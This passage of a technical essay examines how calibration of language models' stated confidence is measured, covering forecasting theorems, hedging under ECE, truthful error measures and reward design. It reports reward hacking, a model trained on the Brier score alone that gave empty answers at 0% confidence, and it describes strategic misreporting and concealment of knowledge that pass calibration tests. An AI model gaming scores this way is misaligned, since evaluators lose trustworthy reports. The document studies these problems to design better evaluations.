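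The principle of maximising sharpness subject to calibration is also partly a conjecture. Gneiting and colleagues suggested that following it is equivalent to making ideal forecasts, but they stated this loosely and did not prove it. They defined three forms of calibration and found that none of them alone guarantees that a forecaster's predictions are at least as spread out as the ideal forecaster's.

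Finally, low sharpness may reflect the subject matter. Nobody can make calibrated forecasts of fair coin tosses that are sharper than 50%. Gneiting and Katzfuss (2014), in *Probabilistic Forecasting*, qualify the principle by saying that the forecaster maximises sharpness "on the basis of the available information set". This is difficult to apply to a test of self-knowledge because the evaluator usually doesn't know what information the model has about itself.

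### The mix of questions

A model that always states 60% confidence, and answers 90% of easy questions and 30% of hard ones correctly, is calibrated on a test that is half easy and half hard. If 80% of the questions are easy, the same model's accuracy rises to 78% and its calibration error is 0.18. On hard questions alone, the error is 0.30. Gneiting and colleagues describe calibration as a joint property of forecasts and outcomes, so a claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete without a description of the questions.

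Honest reports of 90% and 30% stay calibrated however many questions of each kind the test contains. But suppose half of the easy questions were certain successes and the other half had an 80% chance of success. A report of 90% for every easy question would be calibrated on the original test but ten points too high on a test containing only the less certain ones. Dawid (2018) discusses the general problem in *On Individual Risk*, where he argues that a frequency depends on which individuals one counts, and that even theories that start from a single individual's risk end up defining it relative to a particular body of information.

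An evaluator can use this dependence to detect uninformative reports, either by changing the mix of questions or by checking calibration separately for each kind of question. A model could still pass by learning its average accuracy for each kind. If the evaluator divides the questions more finely, the model needs to know more to pass, although that knowledge may be more about the questions than about itself.

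### Forecasts with feedback

So far, the uninformed model has needed to know its overall accuracy, but it doesn't need to if it learns the results as the test proceeds.

In *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian*, Dawid (1982) studied forecasters who predict tomorrow's weather each day after seeing today's. He contrasted them with someone who submits a whole year's forecasts on 31 December and never updates them. He assumed that the daily forecaster is coherent, meaning that their probabilities obey the laws of probability and no combination of bets they consider fair is certain to lose them money.

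Dawid proved that a coherent forecaster expects to be calibrated. If a rule selects infinitely many days using only what the forecaster knows before each outcome, the forecaster must be certain that the average forecast on those days will match the frequency of rain in the long run. The rule might select every day with a forecast near 30%, or every day that follows a rainy one. It cannot select days by their own outcomes, because a set of only dry days could make even a good forecaster seem miscalibrated.

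Dawid found the theorem troubling because it concerns the forecaster's own beliefs, which may be wrong. If a forecaster gives temperatures even odds of exceeding certain values and 80% of them do, a coherent forecaster has to attribute this to chance and continue as before. The theorem does support calibration tests in one respect, since a forecaster whose reported probabilities match the true chances of rain will almost certainly pass in the long run.

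Forecasters who know very little can pass too. Dawid describes one who treats every day as a toss of the same biased coin. After r rainy days out of n, the forecast is (r + 1)/(n + 2), close to the frequency so far. If the frequency of rain settles down, these forecasts will be calibrated, even if the weather follows a pattern the forecaster has missed. A model could do the same by giving its running success rate as its confidence in each answer. To detect this, the evaluator must check calibration on selected cases, such as the days after rain.

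### The theorem of Foster and Vohra

A running average fails if the frequency never settles, and an opponent who controls the outcomes can defeat any fixed rule. If the opponent can work out each forecast in advance, they can make it rain whenever the forecast is below 50% and keep it dry otherwise. Each forecast value is then always wrong in the same direction, by at least 50 percentage points, so the average calibration error never falls below 0.5. *A Matching Lower Bound for Online Smooth Calibration* (2026) credits Oakes and Dawid with the 1985 result that no forecaster can guarantee calibration without randomising.

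Foster and Vohra (1998), in *Asymptotic Calibration*, proved that randomisation reverses this result. A forecaster who knows nothing about the weather but chooses each forecast partly by chance can make the calibration error as small as they like on every possible sequence of outcomes. This holds even if an opponent who knows the forecaster's method and all past forecasts chooses the outcomes, provided the opponent doesn't know the result of the current random draw.

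Hart (2022) reports in *Calibrated Forecasts* that several journals rejected the paper because they thought its theorem could not be true. Hart's own 1995 proof treats forecasting as a game between a forecaster and a "rainmaker". The forecaster wants a low calibration error after T days and may use only N evenly spaced probabilities, which for N = 10 are 5%, 15% and so on up to 95%.

1. Suppose first that the forecaster knows the rainmaker's strategy, including the odds of any random choices. On each day, the forecaster can calculate the probability of rain given everything that has happened and announce the nearest permitted value. Rounding adds at most 1/(2N) to the calibration error.

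2. Chance adds some more. If the forecaster uses one value on n days, the number of rainy days typically differs from its expected value by at most ½√n. The total over all N values is largest when the forecaster uses them equally often, and the average error from chance is then at most ½√(N/T). Once T reaches N³, this is no more than 1/(2N), so the total expected error is at most 1/N.

3. The forecaster therefore has a good reply to every strategy of the rainmaker, provided that they know the strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem removes this condition. In a game with finitely many moves, if one player can secure a certain average result against each strategy that they know in advance, then they also have a single randomised strategy that secures it against all of them.

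So some randomised way of forecasting has an expected calibration error of at most 1/N against every rainmaker. The proof shows that such a strategy exists without constructing it, but explicit procedures exist too, and some are very simple. One finds two neighbouring probabilities, such as 45% and 55%, where it has rained too often after the lower forecast and too seldom after the higher one. The forecaster then picks between them at random, with the odds set so that neither rain nor dry weather is expected to make the calibration record much worse.

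The guarantee is weak for short tests. Hart's bound requires 1,000 forecasts for an expected error of 0.1 and 8,000 for 0.05. With 200 forecasts, the bound is only about 0.2. Halving the error takes eight times as many forecasts under this classical rate, which stood for more than two decades. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond T^(2/3)* (Dai and Fishelson, 2026) gives the first explicit improvement, reducing the factor from 8 to about 7.8. These guarantees cover the worst possible sequence, and on ordinary questions in random order, forecasting the running success rate will usually give a much smaller error.

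### Harder tests

An obvious response is to check calibration on more parts of the sequence. Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, give the example of two dry days followed by two rainy days, repeated forever. A constant forecast of 50% is calibrated overall, on odd days and on even days, but not on days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains.

Adding such checks makes the test harder but doesn't solve the problem. Foster and Vohra review a theorem by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra showing that an uninformed forecaster can eventually satisfy any countable collection of these checks, even one that includes every check a computer program could carry out.

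A later theorem by Sandroni covers any test that reaches a verdict after a fixed number of outcomes. If such a test gives every forecaster who reports the true probabilities at least a 95% chance of passing, whatever those probabilities are, then an uninformed forecaster can also have at least a 95% chance of passing on every sequence. The proof again uses a minimax argument. A forecaster who knew how the outcomes were generated could reach 95% by reporting the true probabilities, so some randomised strategy must reach it however the outcomes are generated.

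Keeping the test secret doesn't help if the forecaster knows which tests the evaluator might use and how likely each one is. A random choice among tests that honest experts pass is itself such a test, so the theorem applies to it. But no single strategy passes all such tests, so a forecaster who doesn't know those probabilities isn't guaranteed to pass.

These theorems don't apply to the Brier score because it isn't a test that every honest expert passes. An expert who correctly gives each toss of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads has a Brier score of 0.25. If the evaluator sets the pass mark below 0.25, this expert fails, and if the mark is 0.25 or higher, anyone can pass by always stating 50%. The Brier score is useful for comparing forecasters on the same outcomes, which a fixed pass mark doesn't do.

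### Asking for a whole theory

An evaluator who asks for much more than one forecast at a time can design a test that uninformed forecasters cannot be sure of passing. In *Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction*, Dekel and Feinberg (2005) require the forecaster to state in advance a probability for every possible sequence of events. They proved that some test of this kind passes the true theory with certainty, while any random method of choosing theories is bound to fail on uncountably many sequences. Their proof assumes the continuum hypothesis, a statement about the sizes of infinite sets that can be neither proved nor refuted from the standard axioms of mathematics.

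Olszewski and Sandroni (2009), in *A Nonmanipulable Test*, removed this assumption and constructed such a test explicitly. They start from a fixed list of infinite sequences that contains a continuation of every possible finite record. Around each listed sequence, the evaluator marks out a region of sequences that share its first outcomes. The evaluator can make the total probability that the forecaster's theory gives these regions as low as they like by requiring longer shared beginnings. The theory fails if the actual outcomes lie inside the regions however small the evaluator makes them. A true theory almost never fails. But if an uninformed forecaster draws a theory at random, there are sequences close to those on the list on which nearly every theory they might draw would fail.

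Olszewski and Sandroni's test can reject an uninformed forecaster, but they don't claim that rejection is likely. A forecaster who can narrow the real process down to a finite list of candidates can still make failure very unlikely. Olszewski and Sandroni also say that they are "not confidently advocating" such tests, which may have other undesirable properties.

This method is also hard to use because it requires so much information. For a test of only 20 right-or-wrong answers, a whole theory contains 1,048,575 forecasts, one for each record that could precede an answer. A tester who sees only the forecasts actually made cannot use the method, and the negative results then hold even if the tester can wait forever. Researchers have therefore looked for other restrictions, such as limits on the forecaster's computing power or on the processes that could have produced the data. Pomatto (2021)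 studied which sets of possible processes allow a tester to separate true experts from strategic forecasters.

### Comparing forecasters

The evaluator's task is easier with a second forecaster. *On comparison of expert* (Kavaler and Smorodinsky, 2017) describes an earlier approach by Al-Najjar and Weinstein, who compared the probabilities that two forecasters had given to the outcomes that occurred. If one forecaster knows the true process, either the comparison identifies that forecaster or the other's forecasts were also close to the truth.

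The ten-question example shows how quickly the evidence can build up. Suppose one forecaster reports 90% and 30% while another always reports 60%. After ten questions, the first has typically given the observed results about eight times as much probability as the second. After 50 questions, the ratio is typically about 28,000.

Feinberg and Stewart instead proposed cross-calibration, which checks each forecaster separately for every combination of forecasts. Of the questions where the informed forecaster says 30% and the other says 60%, the model gets only 30% right. The second forecaster is therefore off by 30 points on these questions, an error that was not visible in the overall figures. A true expert is sure to pass this test whatever the other forecasters do. When a true expert is also being tested, an ignorant forecaster might pass on only a small set of processes (in a topological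 sense).

Comparing forecasters has limits as well. Kavaler and Smorodinsky studied tests that never pick the wrong forecaster when one of the two is right. They proved that any such test must sometimes remain undecided if neither forecaster rules out anything the other considers possible. Comparing two uninformed forecasters also cannot show that either is uninformed. To test self-knowledge this way, an evaluator needs a rival predictor with real information about the model's chances.

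### Informed but unhelpful

The same weakness lets a knowledgeable forecaster hide what they know. *Calibrated Forecasting and Persuasion* (Jain and Perchet, 2026) considers an expert, such as a financial analyst on commission, who benefits from influencing the person who uses the forecasts. The user trusts the expert as long as the forecasts pass a calibration test.

In Jain and Perchet's example, an expert forecasts weather that stays the same from one day to the next with probability 0.8. Over ten days, truthful forecasts of 80% and 20% pass the calibration test, while forecasts of 100% and 0% fail. But the expert can also pass by forecasting 60% and 40%. The expert forecasts 60% on some days with a true chance of 80% and on a smaller number with a true chance of 20%, in proportions that average to 60%. Jain and Perchet proved that, for a broad class of processes, calibration permits exactly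 the forecasts that average truthful ones in this way, so the expert can make forecasts less informative than the truthful ones, but not more.

A model could divide the ten questions into two mixed groups and report each group's average success rate. Three easy questions and two hard ones average 66%, and the remaining two easy and three hard ones average 54%. These reports are perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score rises from 0.15 to 0.236, almost as high as for a constant 60%. An evaluator would see that the reports contain little information, but no score would show whether the model was unable to tell easy questions from hard ones or was concealing that it could.

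### When the theorem applies to tests of models

The Foster–Vohra strategy needs feedback, but many confidence tests give a model each question in a separate conversation and mark the answers afterwards, so the model gets none. On such a test, no strategy can guarantee a low calibration error without knowledge. Suppose the model's confidence reports average m. If every answer is right, the calibration error is 1 − m, and if every answer is wrong, it is m. One of these is at least 0.5, even if the model randomises its reports.

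The theorem does apply if a model learns the results as it goes. This could happen in a long conversation where a user corrects each answer, or in a programming task where the model sees whether its code works before it predicts whether its next attempt will work. It could also happen if the developer adds software that adjusts the model's stated confidence to match its past record. The combined system may then be calibrated on new questions even if the model's self-knowledge has not improved.

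Withholding results during a batch test prevents the model from adjusting its confidence as it goes, but it can still appear well calibrated by reporting the same confidence for every question. To do this, it needs a fair estimate of its accuracy on questions of that sort, which it may have learned in training, where feedback on earlier answers is plentiful. To detect this strategy, the evaluator also has to check resolution, meaning how well the model's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones, or change the mix of questions.

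## Does measuring calibration reward hedging?

With unlimited questions, honest reports and a constant report of the average accuracy both have a calibration error of zero. With a limited number, the constant report tends to have a lower error on the usual measures of calibration. These measures therefore reward hedging, which means reporting a value closer to the average than one's true belief.

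### Two questions

Suppose a model has a 0.4 probability of answering one question correctly and a 0.6 probability of answering another correctly. The evaluator groups answers by the exact confidence stated and calculates ECE. If the model reports these probabilities as its confidence, each answer is in its own group, and each group's accuracy can only be 0 or 1. On the first question, the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.6 if the answer is right and 0.4 if it is wrong, so the expected gap is 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.48. The expected gap on the second question is the same, so the expected ECE is 0.48.

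If the model reports 50% both times, the two answers form one group. The model gets exactly one right with probability 0.52, in which case the gap is zero. Otherwise the gap is 0.5, so the expected ECE is 0.48 × 0.5 = 0.24, half the figure for honest reporting. Even reporting 55% twice, which is too high on average, gives only about 0.27.

The honest model's error comes entirely from chance. ECE counts chance deviations in either direction as error, but deviations within a group partly cancel before the evaluator measures the gap. A model can therefore lower its ECE by putting more answers in the same group.

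*A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* (Hartline, Hu and Wu, 2025) proves that a model never increases its error by replacing all its reports with their average, whatever the outcomes, under ECE or any of the other calibration measures then known. This holds for ECE because averaging the reports merges the groups into one, whose gap is the weighted average of the original groups' gaps, with overconfidence and underconfidence offsetting each other.

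### More questions, and bins

*Truthful Calibration Errors for Multi-Class Prediction* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) gives a general example with n questions whose true probabilities are 1/n, 2/n and so on up to 1. With 100 questions, an honest model reports 1%, 2% and so on up to 100%, so every answer is again in its own group. Its expected ECE is about 0.33 and stays near one third however many questions the evaluator adds. A model that always reports 50% has an expected ECE of about 0.03 on the same 100 questions, and this falls towards zero as the test grows.

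Evaluators usually handle this by sorting reports into bins, such as 0–10% and 10–20%. With ten bins, the honest model's ECE falls to about 0.10, still three times the constant report's. With m bins and n questions, the honest model's error is roughly proportional to √(m/n) and the constant report's to √(1/n). Asking more questions reduces both errors, but the honest model's remains about √m times as large.

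Using fewer bins reduces the reward for hedging but hides more miscalibration. With a single bin, a model's calibration error is zero whenever its average confidence equals its accuracy, even if it is most confident on the questions it gets wrong.

No other way of estimating calibration error solves the problem completely. *A Ranking Approach for Measuring Calibration* (Chatterjee and Barber, 2026) describes a result about predictors whose reports can take any value in some interval, such as 45% to 55%. Every method of estimating their squared calibration error has cases where its average estimate is wrong by at least about 0.125, however much data the evaluator collects. If every report is different, the evaluator sees only one outcome for each. Reports near 50% might all be accurate, or the true chance of success might be 100% for some and 0% for others, and the evaluator cannot tell which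 without assuming that similar reports have similar success rates.

This difficulty is smaller for language models because they use few distinct numbers. In *Beyond 0–100*, Dai and Wang (2026) asked six models to rate their confidence from 0 to 100. Each model used 15 to 28 different values, and its three most common values made up 78% to 92% of its reports. An evaluator can check each common value against many answers, but a model that used only one value would still have an advantage.

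### When the model sees each result

A calibration measure is truthful if forecasters minimize its expected value by reporting their true beliefs. *Truthfulness of Calibration Measures* (Haghtalab, Qiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced this requirement for forecasters who learn each outcome before making the next forecast. A measure that is always zero would be truthful, so the paper also requires a measure to be complete, meaning that the average error of accurate probabilities approaches zero as the sequence grows, and sound, meaning that the average error of wrong probabilities does not.

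Suppose a model forecasts its success on programming tasks that come in threes. The first is a toss-up, and the model is certain to fail the second and succeed on the third. An honest model reports 50%, 0% and 100%. Over 300 tasks, the number of successes among the 100 toss-ups will typically differ from 50 by about four, so even an honest model will typically have some calibration error.

The model can remove this error by misreporting one task in each set of three. It also reports 50% for the task that is certain to fail if the toss-up succeeds, or for the task that is certain to succeed if the toss-up fails. Each set then adds one success and one failure to the 50% group, so the calibration error is zero.

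Haghtalab and colleagues used this example to show that ECE and several alternatives are far from truthful. One of these alternatives, the smooth calibration error, replaces bins with weights that change gradually with the reported probability. It has this problem on almost any sequence of independent outcomes whose probabilities stay away from 0 and 1. An honest forecaster's total error grows with the square root of the number of forecasts, while a strategic forecaster can make it grow far more slowly. Strictly proper scores such as the Brier score are truthful but not complete, since honest forecasts of coin tosses still score 0.25 however long the sequence is.

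Haghtalab and colleagues' own measure, the subsampled smooth calibration error, averages the smooth calibration error over all possible subsets of the forecasts. Many subsets include a toss-up but leave out the later task that the model used to balance it, so the model gains little from balancing. They proved that the measure is complete and sound, and that an honest forecaster's expected error is always within a constant factor of the lowest achievable.

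*Truthful Calibration Measures for Sequential Prediction* (Gokul, Hartline and colleagues, 2026) showed that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful in this setting, even when the outcomes are independent. Suppose a model faces ten toss-ups followed by ten questions it is certain to get right. Once in 1,024 times, it gets all the toss-ups wrong. If it honestly reports 100% for the remaining questions, its record has ten reports of 50% with no successes. If it reports 50% for them instead, its record has twenty reports of 50% with ten successes, which looks perfectly calibrated.

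In a long enough sequence, a complete and sound measure that ignores the order of the forecasts must give the second record a better score. A model that misreports only in this rare case therefore has a lower expected error than an honest one. Gokul and colleagues changed one forecast at a time to extend the argument to measures that depend on order.

The gain from misreporting can be extremely small because the opportunity is rare. Gokul and colleagues subtracted an allowance for chance from the smooth calibration error, set negative results to zero, and added a small multiple of the squared error. Under this measure, the honest forecaster's relative disadvantage shrinks almost exponentially as the sequence of forecasts gets longer, but the guarantee is weak for only a few hundred forecasts.

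### A truthful squared error

Exact truthfulness is possible if the model reports all its confidences before it learns any results, as in most confidence tests. Let rᵢ be the confidence reported for question i, pᵢ the true probability of a right answer, and yᵢ the outcome, which is 1 or 0. In each bin, the evaluator sums the differences rᵢ − yᵢ and squares the total. The error is the sum of these squares over all bins, divided by n².

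Each difference has two parts, since rᵢ − yᵢ = (rᵢ − pᵢ) + (pᵢ − yᵢ). The first depends on the report, while the second is chance and averages zero. If the outcomes are independent, their variances add up, so for each bin

expected squared total = (sum of rᵢ − pᵢ)² + sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)

Adding up the bins gives

expected error = (1/n²) × [sum over bins of (sum of rᵢ − pᵢ)² + sum over all questions of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)]

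The first term in the brackets measures bias, and honest reports make it zero. The second term includes every question once, so it stays the same whatever the model reports and however the evaluator draws the bins. Misreporting therefore cannot have a lower expected error than reporting honestly.

Squaring alone would not achieve this, because the standard squared calibration error also divides each bin's squared total by the number of answers in the bin. This division makes the contribution of chance depend on how the answers are binned. In the two-question case, honest reports of 40% and 60% in separate bins would have an expected error of 0.24, while reporting 50% twice would have 0.12. Hartline and colleagues restored truthfulness by removing the division. Alternatively, the evaluator can sort the answers by confidence and split them into equal-sized bins, so that the division affects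 every bin equally.

Without the division, honest reports in the two-question case have an expected error of (0.24 + 0.24)/4 = 0.12. If the model reports 50% twice, its report is 0.1 too high on one question and 0.1 too low on the other. Both reports fall in the same bin, so these biases cancel and the expected error is again 0.12. The truthful measure removes the reward for hedging but doesn't penalise it. The Brier score penalises it slightly, with an expected score of 0.25 for the hedged reports and 0.24 for the honest ones, where lower is better.

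The tie depends on the test always containing one question of each kind. If the evaluator draws both questions at random from a pool with equal numbers of each, half of all tests contain two of the same kind. The constant report is biased on those tests, which raises its expected error across all tests to 0.125. Lu and colleagues proved more generally that on randomly drawn questions, a calibrated predictor's expected error under this measure is its expected Brier score divided by n. For tests of ten questions drawn from a large pool like the one in the ten-question example, the expected error is 0.015 for honest reports and 0.024 for a constant 60%. With only a few bins, chance can easily hide such a difference in a single test.

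The bins still matter for detecting errors. If both questions are in one bin, a model that reports 60% on the harder question and 40% on the easier one also has an expected error of 0.12. Hartline and colleagues therefore designed a measure that uses two bins and averages the squared error over all possible boundaries between 0 and 1. This measure is truthful, complete and sound. It also changes only slightly when the reports change slightly, whereas binned ECE can jump when a report crosses a boundary.

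All this assumes that outcomes are independent. If several questions concern the same passage and a model that misreads it gets them all wrong, the contribution of chance again depends on the bins.

### Confidence in the top answer

On multiple-choice questions, evaluators often score only the model's confidence in its top-ranked answer. The squared binned error is not truthful in this setting, because the model can change which answer the evaluator checks by ranking a different one first.

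An example from Lu and colleagues shows this for a question with four options. Suppose the model gives the options probabilities of 50%, 25%, 25% and 0%. If it reports these honestly, the evaluator checks the first option, and each such question adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to the chance term. If it instead reports 25% for every option, a fixed rule has to break the tie. Suppose the rule selects an option that does have a 25% chance. The reported confidence is accurate, but the error is lower because the selected option is more predictably wrong. Each such question now adds 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875 to the chance term.

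Lu and colleagues fix this by adding the model's error rate divided by n. If the selected answer has true probability q and the confidence is accurate, each question now contributes q(1 − q) + (1 − q), which equals 1 − q² and is lowest when the model selects its most likely answer. In the example, an honest answer contributes 0.75 per question and the misreport about 0.94. The correction is at most 1/n, or 0.005 on a test of 200 questions, so it hardly changes the measured error on a large test.

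### How bins change rankings

Lu and colleagues also examined how the number of bins affects rankings. They trained image classifiers on CIFAR-100, a collection of small pictures in 100 categories, and saved versions of each classifier throughout training. They adjusted each version's confidences using separate data, then compared all the versions on 5,000 test images.

The table gives the rank correlation between calibration error and classification error for versions of one small classifier. A value near 1 means more accurate versions almost always had lower calibration error, and a negative value means they tended to have higher calibration error.

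| Calibration error | 2,000 bins | 20 bins | 5 bins |
|---|---|---|---|
| ECE for the top answer | 0.97 | −0.01 | −0.28 |
| Squared error for the top answer, uncorrected | 0.97 | 0.05 | −0.12 |
| Squared error for the top answer, corrected | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.27 |
| Squared error for each category, averaged | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.88 |

Changing from 2,000 bins to 5 turned a nearly perfect positive correlation for ECE into a weak negative one. The correlations for the two truthful errors, in the last two rows, never changed sign, although the corrected error for the top answer became much less closely related to accuracy. When Lu and colleagues compared nine different classifiers, the correlation for ECE fell from 0.97 to 0.60 but stayed positive.

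They consider the reversal an artefact of a measure that isn't truthful. With thousands of bins, many answers share a bin with few others, so ECE mostly reflects chance error, which is smaller for accurate, confident classifiers. With five bins, most of the chance error cancels and the remaining miscalibration matters more, so the more accurate versions may also really have been slightly worse calibrated. The truthful errors follow accuracy partly because they behave like a proper score when a classifier is nearly calibrated, so their stability doesn't show which version was best calibrated. Lu and colleagues caution that their ranking guarantees may not hold for language models, whose confidence can be poorly calibrated after the later stages of training.

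The choice of bins affects language models' scores too. Dai and Wang measured GPT-5.2's ECE on 1,000 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. It was 0.082 with 10 bins of equal width, 0.095 with 15 and 0.102 with 20, but 0.051 with 10 bins containing equal numbers of answers. Llama-4-Maverick scored worse with both types of bin, at 0.115 with equal widths and 0.078 with equal numbers of answers. But if one paper reported Llama-4-Maverick's 0.078 and another reported GPT-5.2's 0.082, Llama-4-Maverick would appear to be better calibrated.

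### A benchmark of a few hundred questions

ffrench-Constant and colleagues calculate ECE on the 200 questions of *ConfidenceBench* using 10 equal-width bins. They note that the results are sensitive to this choice and add a smoothed version without bins. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a common alternative that uses 20 bins and takes the square root of the average squared gap between confidence and accuracy. Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very difficult questions, reports calibration error as one of its central measures.

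On a test of 200 questions, much of either figure can be due to chance. Chatterjee and Barber calculated that if a perfectly calibrated model's reports are spread evenly between 0 and 1, its expected squared error with K bins and n questions is about K/(6n). With 20 bins and 200 questions, this gives a typical gap of 13 percentage points. A model that is right half the time and always reports 50% would have a typical gap of only 3.5 points.

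An evaluator can estimate how much error to expect from chance by keeping the model's reports fixed, repeatedly simulating outcomes with the stated probabilities, and recalculating ECE each time. Khan and Misri (2026) did this in *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* for a small model that chooses between user-supplied options. Perfectly calibrated reports would exceed an ECE of about 0.05 in one simulation in twenty for a group of 681 questions, and 0.20 for a group of 25. Because the simulation uses each model's own reports, the threshold is lower for a model that hedges.

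They also found that a low overall ECE can hide larger errors. The model's ECE was 0.073 across all questions but averaged 0.143 when they calculated it separately for each question type. The model was overconfident by 22 points on questions with twelve options and underconfident by 5 points on those with three to five, and these errors partly cancelled in the overall figure.

Chatterjee and Barber propose a measure that needs no bins and averages zero for any calibrated model. The evaluator sorts the answers by confidence, multiplies each answer's error by that of the next one, and averages the products. Under a consistent bias, neighbouring errors tend to have the same sign, which raises the average. On a fixed set of questions, this measure can still reward a misreport, because reporting 49% and 51% in the two-question case gives an expected value slightly below zero. With 200 questions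 and evenly spread reports, their test at the usual 5% significance level detects miscalibration only when the measure exceeds about 0.02, equivalent to a typical gap of about 15 points.

An ECE from a few hundred questions is therefore more useful for diagnosing problems than for ranking models. Evaluators should publish it with the binning rule, the range expected from chance, and the ECE the model would have had if it had always stated its overall accuracy. They should use a proper score, such as the Brier score, to rank models, choose which version to release, or set a training reward. If they need a measure of calibration alone for one of these purposes, they can use the truthful squared error, with the binning rule fixed in advance.

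## What happens when the model chooses the answer on which its confidence is scored?

So far, the answer has been fixed and the score has measured only how well the model's confidence fits it. But in a test of stated confidence, the model also writes the answer. A strictly proper score can then reward the model for answering badly, because it may be easier to predict whether a bad answer is correct.

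### A surely wrong answer

Suppose a model's best answer to a question has a 60% chance of being right. If the model reports 60%, its expected Brier penalty is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. If it instead gives an answer it knows is wrong and reports 0%, its penalty is zero. An honest reporter's expected penalty is p(1 − p), where p is the chance that its answer is right, so the penalty is zero both when the answer is certain to be right and when it is certain to be wrong. The ten-question model could cut its penalty from 0.15 to zero by deliberately answering every question wrong and reporting 0% each time. Its ECE would also be zero.

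An evaluator who looks at accuracy will notice this immediately, but the problem is more serious if the score is a training reward. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model already trained to answer correctly and continued training it on the Brier score alone. It soon gave empty or trivial answers with 0% confidence, which resulted in zero accuracy but a perfect Brier score and ECE.

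Economists face the same difficulty when they pay people both for a decision and for stating their beliefs about it. Pęski and Stewart (2025), in *Non-Distortionary Belief Elicitation*, describe a subject who doesn't know the answer to a multiple-choice question but is sure that one option is wrong. The subject may earn more by choosing that option and confidently reporting that it is wrong. Researchers could avoid this by mentioning the second payment only after the subject has answered, but this is unlikely to work when the task is repeated, as it is thousands of times when training a model.

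Pęski and Stewart ask which beliefs a researcher can pay a subject to report without changing which answer is best for the subject. The researcher can always ask how much the subject expects to earn from the answer, or how much less they expect to earn than the best choice in hindsight would have earned. If a right answer earns a fixed amount and a wrong one earns nothing, expected earnings are proportional to the chance of being right, so the researcher can ask for that chance too.

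This no longer works if the test gives partial credit. Suppose a question asks for a year, and an answer one year off earns half a point. If a model gives 1902 and 1905 a 40% chance each and 1908 the other 20%, answering either 1902 or 1905 earns 0.4 points on average. If it instead gives 1902 a 40% chance and 1904, 1905 and 1906 a 20% chance each, both answers still earn 0.4 points on average, but 1905 has only a 20% chance of being exactly right.

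As the model's belief shifts gradually from the first case to the second, its honest confidence in 1902 stays at 40%, so the best expected payment for that answer changes along a straight line. Its honest confidence in 1905 falls, so under a payment that rewards honesty, the best expected payment for 1905 follows a convex curve. Because the line and the curve cannot coincide throughout, there is a belief along the way at which the two answers tie on expected points but differ in total expected payment. Near that belief, the model does better by choosing the answer with fewer expected points. An evaluator who gives partial credit should therefore ask the model how many points it expects its answer to earn.

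A similar restriction applies to a whole test. Pęski and Stewart show that a researcher can pay for a forecast of how much the score will improve from the first part to the second, but not for the probability that the total score will exceed a cutoff.

### Adding a reward for correctness

Damani and colleagues' method, called RLCR, pays one point for a right answer and subtracts the Brier penalty. With confidence r, a right answer earns 1 − (1 − r)² and a wrong one earns −r². An earlier section used this payment to elicit a model's most likely output along with its probability. If the answer has probability p of being right, the expected reward is

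p − [p(1 − p) + (r − p)²] = p² − (r − p)²

An honest report is still best and earns p², so the model should also give the answer most likely to be right. The 60% answer now earns 0.36, while the one certain to be wrong earns nothing. In the ten-question example, honest reports earn 0.45 per question, and reporting 60% every time earns 0.36.

Pęski and Stewart's payment scheme is equivalent to the RLCR reward. The researcher draws a random number x between 0 and 1. If the subject's reported confidence r is above x, the subject wins a prize if the answer is right. If r is below x, the subject wins the prize with probability x. When the answer has probability p of being right, the chance of winning is ½[1 + p² − (r − p)²], which is the expected RLCR reward, shifted and rescaled.

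The logarithmic score doesn't work in place of the Brier score. An honest reporter's expected reward would be

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

At p = 0.5, the expected score is 0.5 − 0.69, or about −0.19, while a surely wrong answer given with 0% confidence scores zero. A model would therefore score higher by answering wrongly on purpose whenever its best answer had less than about a 65% chance of being right.

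Damani and colleagues give the exact condition that a penalty must satisfy. Let S(p, 1) be the penalty for a right answer given with confidence p, S(p, 0) the penalty for a wrong one, and λ the bonus for being right. If S is proper, a likelier answer never has a lower expected reward if and only if

S(p, 1) − S(p, 0) ≤ λ for every p between 0 and 1

This follows from how an honest reporter's expected reward changes as p rises slightly. The resulting change in the report has no first-order effect, because the honest report was already the best one. The expected reward therefore changes at a rate equal to the difference between the total reward for a right answer and for a wrong one at that confidence, λ − S(p, 1) + S(p, 0). The condition requires that, at any given confidence, the total reward for a right answer be at least as large as for a wrong one.

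For the Brier score, the difference in penalties is (1 − p)² − p² = 1 − 2p. This is never more than 1, so a bonus of one point is just large enough. For the logarithmic score, the difference is ln((1 − p)/p), which grows without limit as p approaches zero, so no finite bonus is enough. Evaluators can still use the logarithmic score if they disallow confidences very close to 0 or 1 and make the bonus large enough for the rest.

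*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) extends this condition to bonuses that vary with the stated confidence. It also connects the condition to Kalai and colleagues' rule, which sets a confidence threshold t, deducts t/(1 − t) points for a mistake and deducts none for abstaining. If an evaluator averages this rule over many thresholds, counting the model as answering whenever its stated confidence is above t, the resulting reward never favours a deliberate mistake. RLCR is one such average, with weight 2(1 − t) on each threshold t.

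### What the joint reward achieved

Damani and colleagues tested RLCR on Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about seven billion parameters. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many responses and training makes those that earn more reward more likely. The 20,000 training questions came from HotpotQA, where the model must combine facts from two paragraphs mixed in with several irrelevant ones. They removed one of the two paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the model would often have reason to be unsure. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence level.

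They compared it with a model they trained in the usual way, on correctness alone, and with a separate classifier, of the same size, which they trained to judge that model's answers. The last four rows give averages over six other datasets of factual, scientific, mathematical and common-sense questions.

| Measure | Correctness only | Correctness only, with separate classifier | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
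| HotpotQA: accuracy | 63.0% | 63.0% | 62.1% |
| HotpotQA: AUROC | 0.50 | 0.66 | 0.69 |
| HotpotQA: Brier score | 0.37 | 0.22 | 0.21 |
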